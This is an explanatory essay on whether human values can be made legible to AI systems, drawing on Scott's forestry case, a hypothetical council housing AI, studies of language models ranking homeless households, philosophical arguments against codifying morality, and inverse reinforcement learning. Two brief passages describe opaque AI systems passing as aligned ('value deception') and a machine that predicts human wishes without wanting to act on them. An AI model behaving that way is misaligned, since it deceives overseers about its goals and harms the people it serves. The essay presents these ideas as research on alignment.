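# Can human values be made legible to AI systems?

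## What it means for human values to be legible to a machine

Human values are legible to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the extent that the system can learn them from data, compare them and act on them. How legible they are is a basic question for AI alignment. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of a recent book on the subject, Nyrup (2026) gives the standard definition of alignment as the effort to ensure that AI systems pursue goals, or encode values, that in some sense match human values and interests.

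The definition assumes that people have values that a machine's goals can match. Those values differ from one town to the next, people fight over them in elections and council meetings, and much of what people value depends on their relationships to one another. If an AI system can take in only a simplified version of these values, its builders may match it very closely to that version and believe they have succeeded. The gap could also close because people's values become simple enough for the machine to take in.

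### Scott's foresters

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word "legibility" the sense it has here. In *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998), he began by asking why states have so often been hostile to nomads, vagrants and other people who move around. He came to see the campaigns to settle them as attempts to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights served the same ends.

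His model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800, when wood was running short and rulers wanted a steady income from timber. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into as many plots as a tree takes years to grow and felled one plot a year, wrongly assuming that every plot would yield the same amount. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had the trees counted instead. His assistants walked abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and tagged every tree they passed. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so they could work out the number of trees of each size from the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, of each size, and checked the results against real trees. With the resulting tables and a few field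 tests, a forester could estimate the yield of an entire forest.

The tables left out nearly everything else about the forest. Villagers fed leaves to their cattle, made medicines from bark and roots, grazed animals and gathered kindling there, and none of it brought the crown any revenue. Scott does not object to the narrowing, since any analysis leaves things out, but he is interested in what the foresters did next. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, until the woods resembled the tables.

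The first planting of Norway spruce was so profitable that foresters made little effort to restore the mixed forest. A single rotation can take eighty years, and the damage took about a century to show clearly. The first spruces had apparently been living off soil that the old forest had built up. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, for the worst cases.

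Scott presents this as a parable. Seabright, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found this strand of it compelling but thought Scott unaware of the biases that storytelling brings. The warning is fair, because we cannot tell from one kind of forest how often simplification goes wrong, and Scott himself credits state simplifications with making public health measures and poor relief possible. The forestry case does illustrate a mechanism, in which someone describes a thing for one purpose, has the power to act on the description, and ends up remaking the thing to fit it.

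Villagers could read the old forest very well, but it was illegible to a distant official who wanted a revenue figure. In *Legibility as a relationship*, a blog post on Scott's idea, MacIver generalizes that legibility is a relation between a system and whoever is trying to understand it. His example is weights and measures. No village's measures were harder to understand than any other's, but a government that dealt with all the villages had an enormous amount of translating to do, and it had the power to make everyone else change. MacIver argues that when two parties need a common standard, the weaker one usually conforms.

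Legibility depends as much on the reader's purpose as on who the reader is. Scott notes that foresters could in principle have applied the same methods to game or grazing land, and their tables would then have described the forest differently. He writes that state officials have no interest in describing an entire social reality and no reason to have one. So the question of whether human values are legible can be answered only once the reader and the purpose are specified.

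Here the reader is a computer system, which has to represent a thing in data that it can process and use; legibility to such a reader is *computational legibility*. The thing to read is the *value landscape*: everything a population cares about, with the way it varies by place, group, relationship and occasion. (An online essay, *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, has a different landscape in mind, a map of how desirable each system of values looks from the standpoint of every other.)

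### A housing office

A hypothetical council housing office has more applicants than flats, so it buys an AI system to read the application files and rank the households. The UK government's *Housing Allocations final report* describes a consensus that need for social housing exceeds supply in many parts of England. English law requires councils to give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including homeless and overcrowded households, and leaves much of the rest to local priorities.

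Some of what the office has to weigh depends on the place. *Fair and flexible*, an older set of UK government guidance for English councils, allowed them to count an applicant's "local connection". In one town that may mean having grown up there, and in another it may mean having a job at the hospital or a mother in the next street. A box on the form for years at the present address captures only part of this.

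Some of it is political. The same guidance let councils count waiting time alongside need, and the two often conflict. A family that arrived last month may be worse off than one that has queued for nine years. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2021), the computer scientist Sanmay Das sets out many defensible ways to resolve such conflicts. He draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's work on "local justice", the principles by which particular institutions share out scarce goods. These include queues and lotteries. Three others depend on how well off a household is, which Das writes as a single number, *w*. An institution can favour the household with the lowest *w* before it receives anything, the one that would have the highest *w* afterwards, or the one whose *w* would rise the most.

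These principles can favour different households. Suppose a flat would raise household A's score from 2 to 5, household B's from 4 to 8, and household C's from 7 to 9. The flat would go to A if the office prioritised the greatest need, to B if it prioritised the largest gain, and to C if it prioritised the best final outcome. The family with nine years in the queue might not come first under any of the three. Even if every number were accurate, the office would still not know whom to house. Das does not think any of these principles is right everywhere. Transplant systems commonly put the sickest patients first even where treating healthier patients earlier might save more life overall, partly because people find it harmful to live in a society that could abandon them.

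Some of it is interpersonal. Suppose one applicant turned down a flat across town two years ago because she had promised the widower next door that she would keep looking after him. The two neighbours know that she refused in order to keep her promise, and this may be the most important fact about where she ought to live. The file records only that she refused an offer, so anyone who reads nothing else will probably count it against her.

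### Predicting, representing, acting, deciding

People who say that a machine "understands" human values may mean any of four things: that it can predict the judgements people would make, that it represents what lies behind those judgements, that it acts on them well, or that it has the authority to settle disputes among them. A system can succeed at one of these and fail badly at another.

Prediction is the easiest to test, and the housing office example resembles a real case in St. Louis, where local services ration help for homeless households. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared large language models (AI systems that learn from and produce text) with three human benchmarks there. For each of ten pairs of households, eight models chose which household should get long-term transitional housing and which should get emergency shelter. Their choices broadly resembled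 those of lay people who had done the same exercise in an earlier experiment.

The second task used real questionnaires from 1,584 assessments of single adults, families and young people. Two models each ranked the households by vulnerability twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings of the same group ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The models' correlations with the official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. The researchers also checked whether the rankings predicted which households had received intensive help. For families and young people, both the models and the official scores did little better than chance. For single adults, the better of the two official scores did best, though not by a wide margin.

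These results are weak evidence about the best AI systems of late 2026. Both ranking models were small ones from 2024, which the team used because the households' data could not leave its own computers. Whether a household gets help also depends on what housing is free that week. The more durable finding is that "people's judgements" were three separate targets: what lay people would choose, what the official score implied, and what caseworkers did. A system can predict one accurately and miss the others, so anyone claiming accurate prediction has to say whose judgements the system predicts. Caseworkers' decisions are themselves a mix of following the expected assignment and departing from it. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of decision, found that caseworkers typically departed from it only for households that would count as less vulnerable.

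Representing the reasons behind a judgement takes more than predicting the judgement. Suppose the office's system learns that caseworkers rarely move people out of one estate, and predicts their decisions almost perfectly from the postcode. It may contain nothing that corresponds to the reason, which is that the residents look after one another's parents. Nobody would notice until the council demolished the estate and rehoused the residents in different places. The caseworkers would then try to keep certain households together, but the system could no longer use the postcode to predict their decisions. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on what anthropology can teach AI research, makes the general point using the term "thick description", an account of an act that includes what it means to the people involved. A gift, a vote or a purchase does not by itself show that meaning, so a system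 that infers values from records of behaviour has only a thin description to work from. This is a reason to doubt that a system that predicts judgements well also represents the reasons behind them, though it does not show that machines can never do so.

Acting on values raises its own problems. Das separates three tasks: deciding which outcomes are desirable, predicting outcomes for each household, and allocating limited resources under fairness constraints. He adds that people learn which answers improve their scores and slant their own to match, as applicants for homelessness services in Los Angeles have reportedly done. An office could understand very well what its residents value and still run a scheme that rewards lying. It could also act decently while knowing almost nothing about them, for example by holding a lottery that gives every applicant an equal chance.

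Authority is different, because reading values accurately does not confer it. Pokharel and colleagues concede that the official scoring systems have biases and inconsistencies, but point out that these systems at least came out of social and political processes through which a society decides how to share benefits and harms. In 1960s Seattle, a committee had the authority to choose which patients received dialysis but read the relevant values badly, leaning heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' own values. Das treats the case as a cautionary tale. An AI system might read those values well and still have no standing to choose between need and waiting time. A council could vote to give it that standing, just as councils adopt points schemes now, but the authority would come from the vote, and residents could take it away again.

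### Illegible now, or for good

When the office's system misses the promise between the neighbours, the most likely reason is that nobody put it in the file. The office could add an interview, and a better model might draw the right conclusion from it. This is present illegibility, a gap between what people value and what existing systems can take in.

Permanent illegibility is the far stronger claim that no future machine could read some part of human values. Failed tests cannot establish it, because they only cover machines that already exist. It needs an argument about what values are or what it takes to know them. Scott leans toward this claim when he speaks of limits "in principle" on what anyone is likely to know about a complex, working order. His best illustration is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the rulebook to the letter, because the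 real work depends on habits and improvisation that no rulebook could contain. But Scott was writing about plans and rules that officials had set down in advance, and his argument does not settle whether a system that learns from examples would have the same limits.

Values can also be illegible for reasons that have little to do with ability. The council may not want to hear about promises, because asking would be slow and intrusive and would give every rejected applicant new grounds for appeal. A stronger AI system would not by itself make the council want to ask, just as better instruments would probably only have helped foresters count timber more precisely.

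### What "reverse alignment" refers to

The reverse-alignment argument is that people and machines can come to match either because builders make machines sensitive to the full range of human values or because people narrow their values to what machines can already handle. On this view, people are already narrowing their values, and the result may be a match that nobody should want.

*The message hidden within the pattern* (*AI and Society*, 2026) makes this argument. It rests on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified version of a value takes over someone's reasoning. In the housing office, councillors, caseworkers and eventually applicants would come to use "need" to mean whatever the score measures. The ranking would then match everyone's judgement even though the system had not improved.

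Others use "reverse alignment" to mean something close to a remedy. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in the *Noema* essay *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, define it as the ambitious redesign of institutions, norms, skills and forms of governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They worry that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society unprepared for it. They foresee productivity gains that never reach workers who had no time to retrain, and machine output that nobody has the capacity to check. They also fear that the powers of governments and large organisations will grow faster than the means of appealing against them. The essay covers twelve areas for investment, from proof of identity to labour retraining, and RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* has since presented the idea as a common agenda for research, government,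 philanthropy and civil society. For the housing office, the programme would mean audit trails, a working appeals process and caseworkers with the skill to challenge a ranking.

The *Noema* programme touches on Scott's concern once. Weyl and colleagues praise India's digital identity system for bringing banking to hundreds of millions of people, but also report that authentication failures have cut some of the poorest off from food rations and pensions. Redesigned institutions, too, can exclude people who cannot meet their requirements for being legible.

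A third use is closer to the *AI and Society* article but rests on a different picture of the machine. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) describe "reverse value alignment" as humans starting to align their values with AI's. They expect this to happen in three stages. In the first, "value deception", opaque systems pass for aligned and people lower their guard. In the second, the transfer of sovereignty, people let AI shape their values and begin to phrase their thoughts to suit it. In the third, "reverse colonization", machine-like ways of thinking take precedence and whatever cannot be computed is marginalized. As a remedy, they propose treating humans and AI as equal subjects, at least in concept, and building limits into AI systems, including limits on how long they operate.

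Their account is more a philosophical projection than a report of measured change, and they admit that it remains hard to confirm whether AI has values of its own. The *AI and Society* argument doesn't depend on AI having values, because people can shrink their idea of need to fit even a paper points form, which has none. A broader review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), lists a milder version of the same danger, that people may drift from their own ideal values by dealing with autonomous systems.

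The rest of this report uses "reverse alignment" as the *AI and Society* article does, to mean a closer match between people and machines that happens because people's values have become simpler.

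## Arguments from before machine learning that values cannot be written down as rules

Well before machine learning became the usual way to build AI, several philosophers and social scientists argued, for different reasons, that no one could write down everything a group of people values, with rules for applying it to every case. If a council had such a document for its residents, a computer could apply their values to any household by following the rules, and nobody's values would need simplifying. But an argument against a complete rulebook may not apply to a machine that works some other way.

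### The rulebook that never closes

Aristotle held that ethical generalizations are true only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) suggests him as the forefather of particularism, a family of modern views that oppose moral principles. In the classic modern argument, *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell claims that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified, meaning that nobody could state it as a finite set of rules that settle new cases. However subtle the person writing the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind, because her view never fitted the rules.

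The housing office could adopt a rule that anyone who refuses a suitable flat drops down the list. It would soon need an exception for illness, and another for people who look after a relative. The applicant who refused because of her promise to the widower next door would need a further exception, since he is not a relative. But an exception for promises would also cover people who made one to hold out for a better flat. The office can fix each problem as it appears, but McDowell claims that new ones will always arise.

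McDowell replaces rules with something like perception. A kind person notices what a situation calls for, which is often gentleness towards someone's feelings. But sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and a kind person has to notice that too, so no rule about feelings alone could amount to kindness. McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex sensitivity, and that their separate names only mark similarities in how it shows itself.

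McDowell contrasts this with a deductive picture, in which a person takes a general principle (comfort friends in trouble), adds a fact (this friend is in trouble) and derives an action. The picture can explain why someone would miss a party to sit with a friend. It doesn't explain why she treated the friend's trouble as the fact that mattered, out of everything that was true that evening. A fixed ranking of her concerns would explain it, but he thinks nobody can supply one.

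McDowell argues that someone who decides case by case, with no formula behind the decisions, can still be consistent. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he continues with 1004, 1008, and sincerely thinks he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers didn't exclude this, because any finite run of answers fits more than one continuation. On McDowell's account, other people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, which comes from human nature and a common life. If even arithmetic relies on that shared sense, moral judgement can rely on it without being arbitrary.

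This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that morality has no code. "Add 2" is a code, even though it depends on shared human reactions as much as kindness does. To argue that morality lacks one, McDowell relies on Aristotle and on how implausible the alternative should look to anyone unprejudiced. That seems a reasonable bet, but it isn't a proof. If he is right, no finite rulebook can settle every new case when applied mechanically. He doesn't object to rules that work most of the time.

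### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a more specific reason why codes might fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the core of his particularism, the holism of reasons: a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but a person protesting against an intrusive law may break it because doing so is illegal.

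Dancy's target includes more than absolute rules such as "never break a promise". Many philosophers who reject absolute rules accept contributory ones, on which breaking a promise always counts against an act even if something else outweighs it. A council's points scheme has this form. It computes a score

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each *x* records a feature of the household and each weight *w* stays the same whatever else is in the file. If Dancy is right, some of those weights should change sign from case to case. Refusing a flat may be a sign that one household's need is low. For the widower's neighbour, it is a sign of how badly she needs to stay where she is.

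The best reply is that a code can allow for this. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the applicant refused an offer and x₂ is 1 if a neighbour depends on her. The office could set w₁ at −10 and add a term, 15x₁x₂, which applies only when both are true. A refusal would then usually lower an applicant's score by 10 points, but it would raise this applicant's by 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of Dancy argue similarly that whether a reason counts for or against an act might itself follow rules. They point out that Immanuel Kant, who defended moral principles, seems to have thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits it. Dancy replies that any such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

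A code that matched the right decisions only by accident would still serve the housing office, provided somebody could find it. That would be difficult, because thirty yes-or-no features make 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations, too many for a committee to agree a weight for each. Holism therefore rules out simple addition and makes it very unlikely that anyone could write the full code by hand, but it does not show that no code exists.

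### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be a pattern, whether or not anyone can state it. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they start from how moral judgements change with new information. Someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he did wrong. She learns that he broke it to save a life, and changes her mind. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and changes it back. Each time, she responds to a fact that anyone could report without moral language.

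People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and largely agree with each other. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share something and that learners have come to recognize it. What the examples share may be enormously complex, and it may have the form "either this, or that, or the other". But if wrong acts had nothing in common apart from being wrong, it would be incredible that people could apply the word so consistently.

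Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the particularists. One of his objections, taken from Jay Garfield, is that if the common pattern is simple enough to learn, it is strange that nobody has managed to write it down, and if it is very complex, someone needs to explain how a child learns it. Another comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects recognised robins as birds faster than they did penguins. Her results suggest that people learn what typical birds are like, and that there may be no interesting feature that every bird shares. Tsu also draws on John Horty's work on defaults, which are rules of thumb with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can infer that Tweety flies, and will withdraw the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

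These are good objections to the claim that every concept has a common core, but much weaker arguments that a machine could not learn a concept without one. A program can store a typical case and measure how far a new case is from it, and it can store defaults along with the conditions that cancel them. Both are patterns in the ordinary sense, even if neither is the kind that Jackson, Pettit and Smith had in mind.

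Garfield's dilemma is the more serious challenge, but it seems to assume that what people can learn and what they can write down are roughly the same. People learn to recognise faces without being able to write down how they do it. The pattern argument therefore gives some reason to think that there is something for a machine to learn. It doesn't establish how many examples the machine would need, or whether it would start with the same sense of similarity as a child.

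### Knowledge that nobody can hand over

Even perfect rules can't be applied without information, and Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central planners could never have enough of it. Economists had treated the problem as calculating the best use of all available resources, given everyone's preferences. Hayek objected that no one person ever has all these facts, because they are scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. He added that each person knows best how much their own ends matter to them.

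Hayek was thinking of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the decision may depend on one of those details. So the planner has to leave some decisions to the person on the spot. Hayek's solution was prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economize, though few of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

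Prices would not help the housing office much, since what a household would pay for a flat depends on its income as well as its need. But Hayek's argument against statistics applies directly to the office, because the column headed "offers refused" groups the widower's neighbour with everyone who refused a flat because they disliked the wallpaper. The argument rules out a central authority that takes direct account of local circumstances using statistics alone, but not one that receives fuller reports. Hayek says that others can use such knowledge if the person who has it actively cooperates. The neighbour could tell a caseworker about her promise, but she would have to know that it mattered, and somebody would have to ask her again when the widower moved in with his daughter.

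Some knowledge is hard to pass on because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, then recognised the man when he saw a film of him walking about.

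Polanyi explains this by distinguishing our awareness of what we attend to from our awareness of what we rely on. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Similarly, a doctor attends to the disease while relying on signs she may be unable to list. Medical students cannot learn to do this from a textbook and have to practise under a teacher. Polanyi says even the best instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by his own effort.

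Tacit knowledge is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a machine by interviewing experts and typing in their answers, but someone who watches what the experts do may still be able to state what they know. In one of the experiments Polanyi describes, researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when questioned, while the researchers knew exactly which syllables preceded the shocks.

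Scott, who described foresters remaking the woods to fit their tables, called practical knowledge of this sort *metis*, a Greek word for cunning or know-how. He meant the skills that people acquire by coping with a changing local environment. The blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) notes that he contrasts metis with the objectifying knowledge of modern science throughout the book. One of his best examples is the advice, which legend credits to Squanto, to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear. An almanac's planting date will be wrong in a late spring, whereas the timing of the oak leaves varies with the weather and the particular valley. But the advice is itself a short rule, so at least some metis can be written down as rules, provided they refer to local conditions.

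The blogger Scott Alexander defends explicit rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply to the economist Glen Weyl. He argues that critics of planning keep citing the same few disasters and ignore successes such as mass vaccination and the American interstate highways. He grants that rules leave things out, but says they are meant to be constraining, to protect against bias and corruption. Anyone can inspect a formula, but no one can inspect the hunch that leads an official to turn down an applicant. He also cites research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis more accurately than doctors did using their own judgement. Doctors who could consult the formula and overrule it usually still did worse than the formula alone.

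This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that local judgement is always better. The Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients by their social worth relied on judgement rather than a formula, and a lottery would have been fairer. But Alexander's examples are as selective as those he complains about. Everybody also agreed what the psychosis formula was supposed to predict, an advantage that the housing office lacks. The record supports using crude rules where people share an aim and distrust the officials. It gives no reason to think that a rule contains everything people value, and Alexander doesn't claim that it does. He says that judgement sometimes does better than rules, and that one can often test when it does.

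### Two careers and a small raise

Hayek accepted that even a single mind that knew everything could allocate resources only by attaching to each a numerical index of its importance, an idea that later philosophers attacked. With such an index, any option is better than, worse than, or equal to any other. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argued for a fourth relation, which she called parity.

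Her case starts from the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and others had used before her. Suppose someone choosing between training as a midwife and as a cabinetmaker has thought hard about both and thinks neither is the better life. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose the cabinetmaker's pay rises by £500 a year. Cabinetmaking with the raise is clearly better than cabinetmaking without it, yet the person still does not find it better than midwifery, so the two careers were not equal to begin with. No single numerical scale can reproduce these judgements, because two numbers must be equal if neither is larger.

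One objection is that one career may be better and she just can't tell which. Chang replies with cases where such ignorance is hard to believe, such as whether coffee or tea tastes better to the person drinking them. John Broome suggests instead that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so there is no sharp fact about which career is better for the small raise to change. His suggestion is harder to dismiss, and philosophers still disagree about it.

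Chang also denies that such options are incomparable. Mozart was plainly a more creative artist than a talentless sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with this one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. It would be odd if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even though neither is better and they are not equal. But arguments that proceed by small steps are often distrusted, because a similar one leads to the false conclusion that no number of grains makes a heap.

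Whatever the right account of parity, a computer can easily store judgements like these as a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Say midwifery scores 8 for security and 4 for creative satisfaction, while cabinetmaking scores 4 and 8. The chooser isn't committed to an exact exchange rate, so let the weight on security be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on satisfaction. One career counts as better only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range. Suppose the £500 lifts the cabinetmaker's security score to 4.2, and a much larger raise would lift it to 6.

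| Career | Total if security has weight 0.4 | Total if security has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Midwife | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| Cabinetmaker | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| Cabinetmaker with £500 raise | 6.48 | 5.72 |
| Cabinetmaker with large raise | 7.20 | 6.80 |

Cabinetmaking with the small raise ranks above plain cabinetmaking at both ends of the range, but still ranks below midwifery at one end. With the large raise, it ranks above midwifery at both ends. So if parity exists, no single numerical scale can represent everything people value, and neither can any machine that depends on one. The objection doesn't apply to machines that can leave some pairs unranked.

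A choice still has to be made when a flat can go to only one of two households and the ordering does not rank them. In later work Chang argued that a person whose options are on a par can commit herself to one and so create a reason to prefer it. A system that chooses for her, however sensibly, does not make that commitment.

### What "cruel" picks out

Chang assumes that everyone can recognise the qualities they are weighing. The last argument is about whether an outsider could recognise them. Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "tactful" both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts behind them thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "wrong".

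Tsu quotes a later essay in which McDowell argued that there may be no way to group together exactly the acts people call cruel using only neutral descriptions of who did what, to whom, and what happened next. For example, people don't call a surgeon cruel for causing agony, but they may call a hostess cruel for politely asking after a guest's dead son. The concept would be "shapeless" to an outsider who had only the neutral descriptions. The outsider could memorise a long list of cruel acts and still not know whether the next act was cruel, because only someone who sees the point of calling things cruel can judge new cases.

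Tsu's own example is an elderly man who puts on bright costumes and dances in front of his even older parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone called them pious.

The example shows that a surface resemblance is not enough. But the foreigner could presumably learn by living there for a while or by asking. Showing that no outsider could ever understand the values requires a much stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two versions. The weaker is that the meaning of "cruel" contains no neutral description of cruel acts. This may well be true, but someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover a neutral description that fitted them all. The stronger version is that no such description exists. Philosophers who believe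 in moral principles want an argument for that, and reflection on what words mean seems unlikely to provide one. As Tsu points out, McDowell claims only that there need not be such a description.

Most parties to the dispute also accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If that is right, a complete neutral description of an act determines whether it was cruel, so in principle there is a function from descriptions to verdicts. The function might be an unmanageably long list that explains nothing, which is why neither side counts it as a moral principle.

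Whether a machine could learn enough of the function from a sample depends on whether cases that it treats as similar mostly get the same verdict. Tsu gives the example of jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. They look unrelated on a chemist's measure of similarity but closely related on some others. Similarly, a learner with the wrong measure will find cruelty shapeless. Shapelessness means that not every measure of similarity will let a learner pick up the concept from neutral descriptions, but a learner might still acquire one that does.

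### Learning from cases

McDowell, Dancy and Scott were arguing about instructions written in advance, and none of them thought that people acquire their values from such instructions. In McDowell's account, a teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases without further advice. McDowell finds this remarkable, and thinks it would be even harder to explain if the pupil had to guess a universal formula from the same few lessons. Polanyi's medical students learn in much the same way. A machine that learned from cases would be doing roughly what these writers say people do, so most of their objections to rulebooks would not apply to it.

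A trained system is still a code in a literal sense, because it consists of a finite set of numbers and instructions for using them. If such a system gave acceptable verdicts in every new case, morality would be codifiable, though not as a set of principles that anyone could read. McDowell would probably not accept the verdicts alone as evidence of understanding. He imagines a person adding 2 repeatedly who correctly follows 1000 with 1002 and 1004, but feels that sheer habit has taken over and no longer sees the numbers as continuing the series. A system that predicts caseworkers' decisions from a postcode can similarly give the right answers without understanding.

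Other difficulties apply to learned systems as much as to written rules. No method can learn from a promise that nobody recorded. A learned system that reduces everything to one score will misrepresent the choice between midwifery and cabinetmaking just as a points form would. McDowell's pupil succeeds only "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life", which a machine does not have in the way a child does. In a footnote, McDowell allows that someone can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it is close enough to their own. His argument cannot settle whether a machine could get that close by studying what people do and say. Researchers began by studying what people do.

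## Learning values from behaviour, 2000 to 2022

Programmers have usually given a machine its goal by writing it down, either as instructions or as a quantity to maximise. McDowell's doubts about rulebooks apply to written goals too. In the 2000s, people who worried about powerful AI were also concerned that a machine might pursue an incomplete goal much harder than any person would. Some of them concluded that a machine would have to learn what people value instead of being told.

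### A wish with something left out

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a story about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building. The device doesn't take requests in English, so the user sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

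The user wanted her to be alive, but also unhurt and not traumatised. He or she would have sacrificed the family dog to save her, but would rather not have. Yudkowsky argues that the list of such judgements is very long, though finite. He measures its extent by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of the judgements. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of a person's morality, because nobody can foresee which values the device will affect in granting it.

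The user's patches resemble the housing office's growing list of exceptions for people who refuse a flat. But McDowell thought no finite list would ever be complete, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a complete list exists and is far too long to write by hand. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine could in principle store the whole list.

The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* defines a related thesis, that value is fragile, as the claim that losing even a small part of what people value could lead to results most of them would find unacceptable. Similarly, a caller who gets one digit of a friend's phone number wrong does not reach the friend at all. A future that kept every human value except novelty might consist of people reliving one perfect experience forever.

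The phone number is a loaded comparison, because similar numbers reach unrelated people. A points scheme that ignores promises treats the widower's neighbour badly but may still house most people sensibly. The Outcome Pump is so dangerous because it searches so many options. The office chooses among a few hundred households, while the pump searches every outcome that physics allows, and one of those outcomes very likely scores superbly but is terrible in a way the score leaves out. So the case for fragility is strongest for systems that search very widely, and much weaker for a points form.

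In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argued that the problem was solvable, though not by any simple design, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". In a 2024 note added to the Outcome Pump story, he objected to reading it as a prediction that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. He said the story was about how much a machine would have to *want*. A machine could predict all the user's judgements about the fire and still not act on them.

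### Working backwards from what people do

Computer scientists already had a method for learning goals from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked on the reverse problem, in which the program observes behaviour and must infer the reward function. In their survey, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe this as a way to model another agent's preferences without specifying a reward by hand.

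The method starts with a simplified description of the person's world. It lists the possible states, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The *value* V of a state is the reward there plus the discounted rewards of everything that follows if the person carries on as usual. The person's behaviour is optimal if, in every state *s*, the action they take, a*, leads to at least as much value on average as any alternative *a*:

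Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here *s′* stands for each possible next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition from the standard theory of optimal choice. Since V depends on the rewards, the inequalities limit what the rewards can be.

Suppose the widower's neighbour chooses every evening between visiting him at his flat and going to the cinema, and always visits him. Let *w* be the reward for a visit and *c* the reward for an evening at the cinema, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Visiting him every evening is worth w + 0.9w + 0.81w + … = 10w. Going to the cinema once and then returning to her habit is worth c + 9w. Her behaviour is therefore optimal if 10w ≥ c + 9w, or w ≥ c.

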